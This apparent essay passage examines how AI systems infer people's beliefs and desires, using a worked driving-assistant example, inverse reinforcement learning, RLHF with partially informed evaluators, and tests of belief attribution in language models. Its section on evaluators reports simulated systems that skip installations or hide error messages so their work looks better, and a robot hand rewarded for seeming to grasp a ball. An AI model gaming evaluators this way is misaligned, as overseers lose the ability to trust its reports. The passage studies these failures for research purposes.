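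The principle of humanity doesn't require us to decide that. In their place, with their experience of animals and none of meteorology, we could easily have believed the same thing. Rationality maximization gives the same result for any theory that was reasonable on the evidence they had. Some of their theories were probably unreasonable even on that evidence, and for those Williams has to rely on what people said and did. For example, if they left out meat whenever it thundered, the interpretation that makes them least unreasonable might still be that they thought something in the sky was hungry.

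## An AI that knows more than the people it interprets

AI researchers often try to have systems learn what people want by observing what they do. In one common method, inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers the desires that would best explain a person's choices. It faces the same problem as Karl's interpreter, because every choice fits many combinations of belief and desire. The standard solution is to assume that the person knows the relevant facts and, apart from random slips, chooses the best option. This assumption is a principle of charity, and it can make the system badly misjudge what the person wants when the system knows something the person doesn't.

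### The closed bridge in numbers

Suppose a driving assistant knows that the bridge is closed and sees Ana take the bridge road. Based on her past trips, it assigns a probability of 0.95 that she wants to reach the town quickly and 0.05 that she wants to visit the riverbank. To revise these figures using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each desire by the probability that someone with that desire would take this road, then divides each product by their sum.

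The second of those probabilities depends on what Ana believes. If she wants speed and knows about the closure, she will almost certainly take the motorway, so the chance of seeing her on the bridge road is 0.02. If she wants speed but is relying on yesterday's crossing, the chance is 0.9. If she wants the riverbank, the chance is 0.9 whether or not she knows about the closure.

| Ana's desire | Prior | Prior × chance of this road, if she knows of the closure | Prior × chance of this road, if she relies on her own evidence |
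|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| Riverbank | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| **Revised probability of riverbank** | | **0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70** | **0.045 / 0.900 = 0.05** |

An assistant that assumes Ana knows about the closure becomes fairly confident that she wants to see the river. If it instead models the evidence she has, it learns nothing from this trip about her desires, because a driver with that evidence would take the road whether or not she wanted to see the river.

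More data makes the first assistant worse. Suppose the bridge closes again next month, and Ana again hears nothing and takes the road. Each trip multiplies the odds in favour of the riverbank by 45, so after two trips the assistant gives the riverbank a probability of 0.99.

The assistant doesn't have to decide in advance whether Ana knows about the closure. If it thinks there is an even chance that she has heard the news, the probability of the riverbank rises only to about 0.09. Even if it is 90 percent sure, the probability is about 0.30. Seeing which road she takes also lowers the probability that she knows about the closure, from 0.5 to about 0.07. So a rough guess about her evidence is enough to prevent most of the damage, as long as the assistant remains uncertain about it.

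The assistant is sometimes right to assume that Ana knows whether the bridge is open. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the bridge is open, but knows that Ana has just spoken to the chief engineer. Seeing her take the road raises that probability to about 0.93.

### Inferring beliefs along with desires

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers beliefs and desires together. They extended earlier work, including a 2011 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum on how people attribute the two jointly.

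The simulated agent walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The probability that it takes an action *a* is proportional to e^(α × EU(*a*)), where EU(*a*) is how good the agent expects the results to be, given its own beliefs. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the best option more reliably. The agent may also give in to temptation, because it values a meal more when the meal is close. The program considers many possible agents with different beliefs, tastes and degrees of impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably took the observed route.

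In one scenario, the agent takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. If it was confident that the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains the route. If it didn't expect the shop to be open, we can't infer from the route whether it likes noodles, because it may have gone that way to avoid walking past a doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words, without telling them what the agent liked or knew. One person wrote that the agent was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above avoiding temptation. The same was true of 31 people who explained a different walk.

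This shows that a program can reach the explanations people find natural. But the curse of knowledge affects people too, so a program that closely copied their judgements would copy that error. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

Their program also has to start with assumptions about which beliefs are likely. In the paper it treats a wide range of beliefs as equally probable, which is reasonable for a stranger in a grid. Doing the same for Ana would waste information, since the assistant may know that she crossed the bridge yesterday and that her radio is off.

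People's beliefs also change as they gain experience. Someone who has just moved to Ana's town will choose poor routes for a few weeks, and a system that assumed the newcomer knew the roads would conclude that she preferred those routes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what such a person wants while she is still learning how to get it. They assume only that her choices improve over time in one of two mathematically defined ways. They prove that the system will do well with some methods of inference, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

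### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises when people judge an AI system's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare two pieces of behaviour and developers train the system to produce more of what they prefer. The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring behaviour *s* to behaviour *s′* is

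σ(β(G(*s*) − G(*s′*))),

where G is how much the evaluator values what actually happened, β is how consistently she chooses, and σ converts any number into a probability.

But an evaluator may see only a log file, so her choice depends on what she thinks happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces G with its average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A developer who applies the standard formula to her choices treats her as if she had seen everything the system did, which is the mistake the driving assistant made about Ana.

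In one of their examples, a system has to install a software package called NumPy. If the installation succeeds, the log is silent, but it is also silent if the system skips the installation. The system can instead produce a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues simulated the evaluator and compared the standard method with one that took her beliefs into account:

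| Evaluator's confidence, on seeing a silent log, that the package is installed | Standard method | Method that models her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | skips the installation | installs it with the normal log |
| 0.1 | installs it with the long log | installs it with the normal log |

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the system's work looks better than it is. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives something up to make a good impression. They prove that if chance plays no part in what the evaluator sees and the standard method leads a system away from the best behaviour, the system must do at least one of the two.

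Modelling the evaluator's beliefs did not always work. In two further cases, the system had to install a different package and could hide any error messages. The improved method found the best behaviour in one case, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck, but still hid errors in the other. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so the system can learn from her feedback only the average value she places on these two kinds of success. Many different sets of values fit that average, including some in which she likes errors to be hidden. Lang and colleagues also prove that when her feedback settles what she values, small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values.

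These examples are tiny, and nobody could list everything an evaluator thinks might have happened during a long task, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe her beliefs in terms of a few features she cares about. They begin with a well-known training failure from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded it. Lang and Forré point out that if we know what the evaluators believed, we can credit the reward to grasping the ball instead of to hovering in front of it.

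They also discuss an evaluator who overlooks a security flaw in some code. To put numbers on this, suppose that she gives 2 points for code that works and takes off 5 for a security flaw. The system has already learned the first figure from other examples. She now gives 2 points to a working program with a flaw she hasn't noticed. What the system learns from this depends on what it assumes about her:

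- If it assumes that she saw the flaw, it concludes that flaws don't matter to her, since she gave the program exactly what working code is worth.
- If it knows that she missed the flaw, it learns nothing about her attitude to flaws. For all it can tell, she might even like them.
- If she then notices a flaw in another working program and gives it −3, a system that models her beliefs can work out that a flaw costs 5 points.

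Knowing what Ana believed keeps the system from drawing a false conclusion, but it still needs an example in which she recognises the thing it will ask about. That might be a day when she hears about a closure before she sets out.

Lang and Forré admit that we don't have a list of the features a real person cares about. They show that a system could sometimes do without that list if its own, richer set of features could represent everything in the person's set, and they suggest that large AI models might supply such a richer set. Their paper is entirely theoretical, so we don't know whether this would work with real evaluators.

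### Do language models accept that a user is wrong?

A chatbot has an easier task than the driving assistant when its user states a belief outright. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the models included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o acknowledged users' stated beliefs 98.2 percent of the time when they were true, but 64.4 percent when they were false. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

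According to a Nature Asia press release on the study (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe that...". When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent. For older models, the figures were 38.6 and 15.5 percent.

The newer models could therefore usually accept that somebody believed a falsehood, but they corrected users when the question was only about what the user believed. This looks more like a habit of correcting people than an inability to represent false beliefs, though it is still a serious fault in an interpreter. A doctor who asks what a patient believes about his illness needs to hear the false beliefs as well as the true ones. In the test, the models tended to acknowledge only the beliefs they would have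 endorsed themselves.

Questions like these reveal the belief. To interpret Ana, a system has to infer her belief from what she has seen, as children do when they predict where Sally will look for her ball. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 study, language models answered standard stories of this kind almost perfectly. But the study notes that small changes can make them fail, such as making the container transparent or asking about the person who moved the object. If the box is transparent, Sally can see whether the ball is inside, and a model that still says she will be wrong is probably following the familiar version of the story.

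Newer models do better on harder questions about who knows what. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports scores on a strict measure that requires consistent answers to several versions of the same problem. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. The models did worse at listing everyone who had the relevant information than at saying what one person believed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) credits some of the progress in this area to models that reason at length before they answer.

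These newer results concern third parties, and the models in the 2025 study already had less trouble with those. They don't show whether GPT-5.5 would still correct a user who asked only what she herself believed.

### What each rule would require

The driving assistant would use a different belief in its calculation under each principle of charity, and some principles require more information about Ana than others.

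| Rule | What Ana believes about the bridge | What the assistant needs | Probability of riverbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth maximization | it is closed | the facts about the bridge | 0.70 |
| Agreement maximization | it is closed | its own beliefs about the bridge | 0.70 |
| Knowledge maximization | undecided | a record of what Ana could have observed, and a standard for knowledge | undecided |
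| Principle of humanity | it is open | the same record, and a model of how people usually reason | 0.05 |
| Rationality maximization | it is open | the same record, and a model of reasonable inference | 0.05 |

The first two rules are the easiest to implement and give the worst result. An assistant can follow them without any information about Ana's situation, which is probably one reason designers so often start by assuming that people know the facts.

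The other three rules need a record of what she could have observed, such as which roads she has driven, which signs she passed and whether anyone phoned. To keep a complete record, the assistant would have to watch her uncomfortably closely. But the calculation with an uncertain assistant shows that the assistant can do well with much less information, such as when the road closed and that it has no warning signs.

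A record of a person's observations doesn't show what she learned from them, and philosophers have found it hard to describe someone's evidence without assuming something about her mind. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the system the evaluator's beliefs directly. That works for a simulated evaluator, but a real assistant would have to estimate a real person's beliefs.

To maximize knowledge, the assistant would also need a standard for when an observation gives someone knowledge, for example when they glimpse a road sign in thick fog. Even with that standard, the rule wouldn't determine whether Ana thinks the bridge is open. Williamson's tie-breaking clause would settle that, but to apply it the assistant would have to work out what Ana would have known if the engineers had found no crack.

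With a model of inference, the assistant can get more directly from yesterday's crossing to today's belief. Designers could base the model on how people ought to reason or on how they do. The choice makes no difference in Ana's case, but an assistant with a model of how people actually reason would more quickly identify the gambler's belief that red is due.

### When people interpret the AI

Some philosophers have applied theories of interpretation in the opposite direction, to interpret AI. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank whose program, SmartCredit, gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and nobody can answer by pointing to the program's calculations. Cappelen and Dever argue that the answer lies in how the programmers trained the program and how the bank uses it. Very roughly,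 its output is about high risk because the programmers trained it on cases that people had labelled as high or low risk.

Suppose SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. Its output might mean "high risk" and often be wrong about speculators, or it might mean "bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk". Different theories of how training determines meaning could support different answers.

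Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories using a version of Williamson's rule that maximizes the interpreters' knowledge rather than the program's. They say this is because we attribute meanings to AI systems mainly to learn from them. The better theory of SmartCredit is therefore the one that lets the bank learn more from the program's output. Which theory does so depends partly on how many of the bank's customers speculate in bitcoin.

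It seems to follow that the same program could mean different things at two banks with different customers. That may be acceptable for a tool, whose meaning could well depend on what people use it for, but not for Ana, whose beliefs about the bridge don't depend on what anyone hopes to learn from her. Yet Cappelen and Dever allow that AI systems, if they have interests, might want to interpret *us* by a rule that maximizes the systems' own knowledge, or even their power. Under such a rule, Ana's evidence would matter only to the extent that it helped the system learn.

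Chalmers stays closer to Lewis's original project. He proposes "thought logging", in which one system keeps a running list of another's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, and that it is 80 percent confident that a certain queen move will achieve this. This is more practical than interpreting Karl, because developers have nearly complete information about the computations in their own systems.

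Chalmers stresses that finding out which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. The driving assistant would use the same concepts (Ana, the bridge and being closed) whether it concluded that the bridge was closed or that Ana *believed* it was. A useful log would have to distinguish these two conclusions.

Existing methods can do a little of this. Researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of Othello pieces from the internal activity of a network that plays the game. When they altered that activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. But a standard probe tests only for the proposition it was trained to find. To check whether the assistant had attributed its own information about the bridge to Ana, developers would have to think of that possibility first and then build a probe for it.
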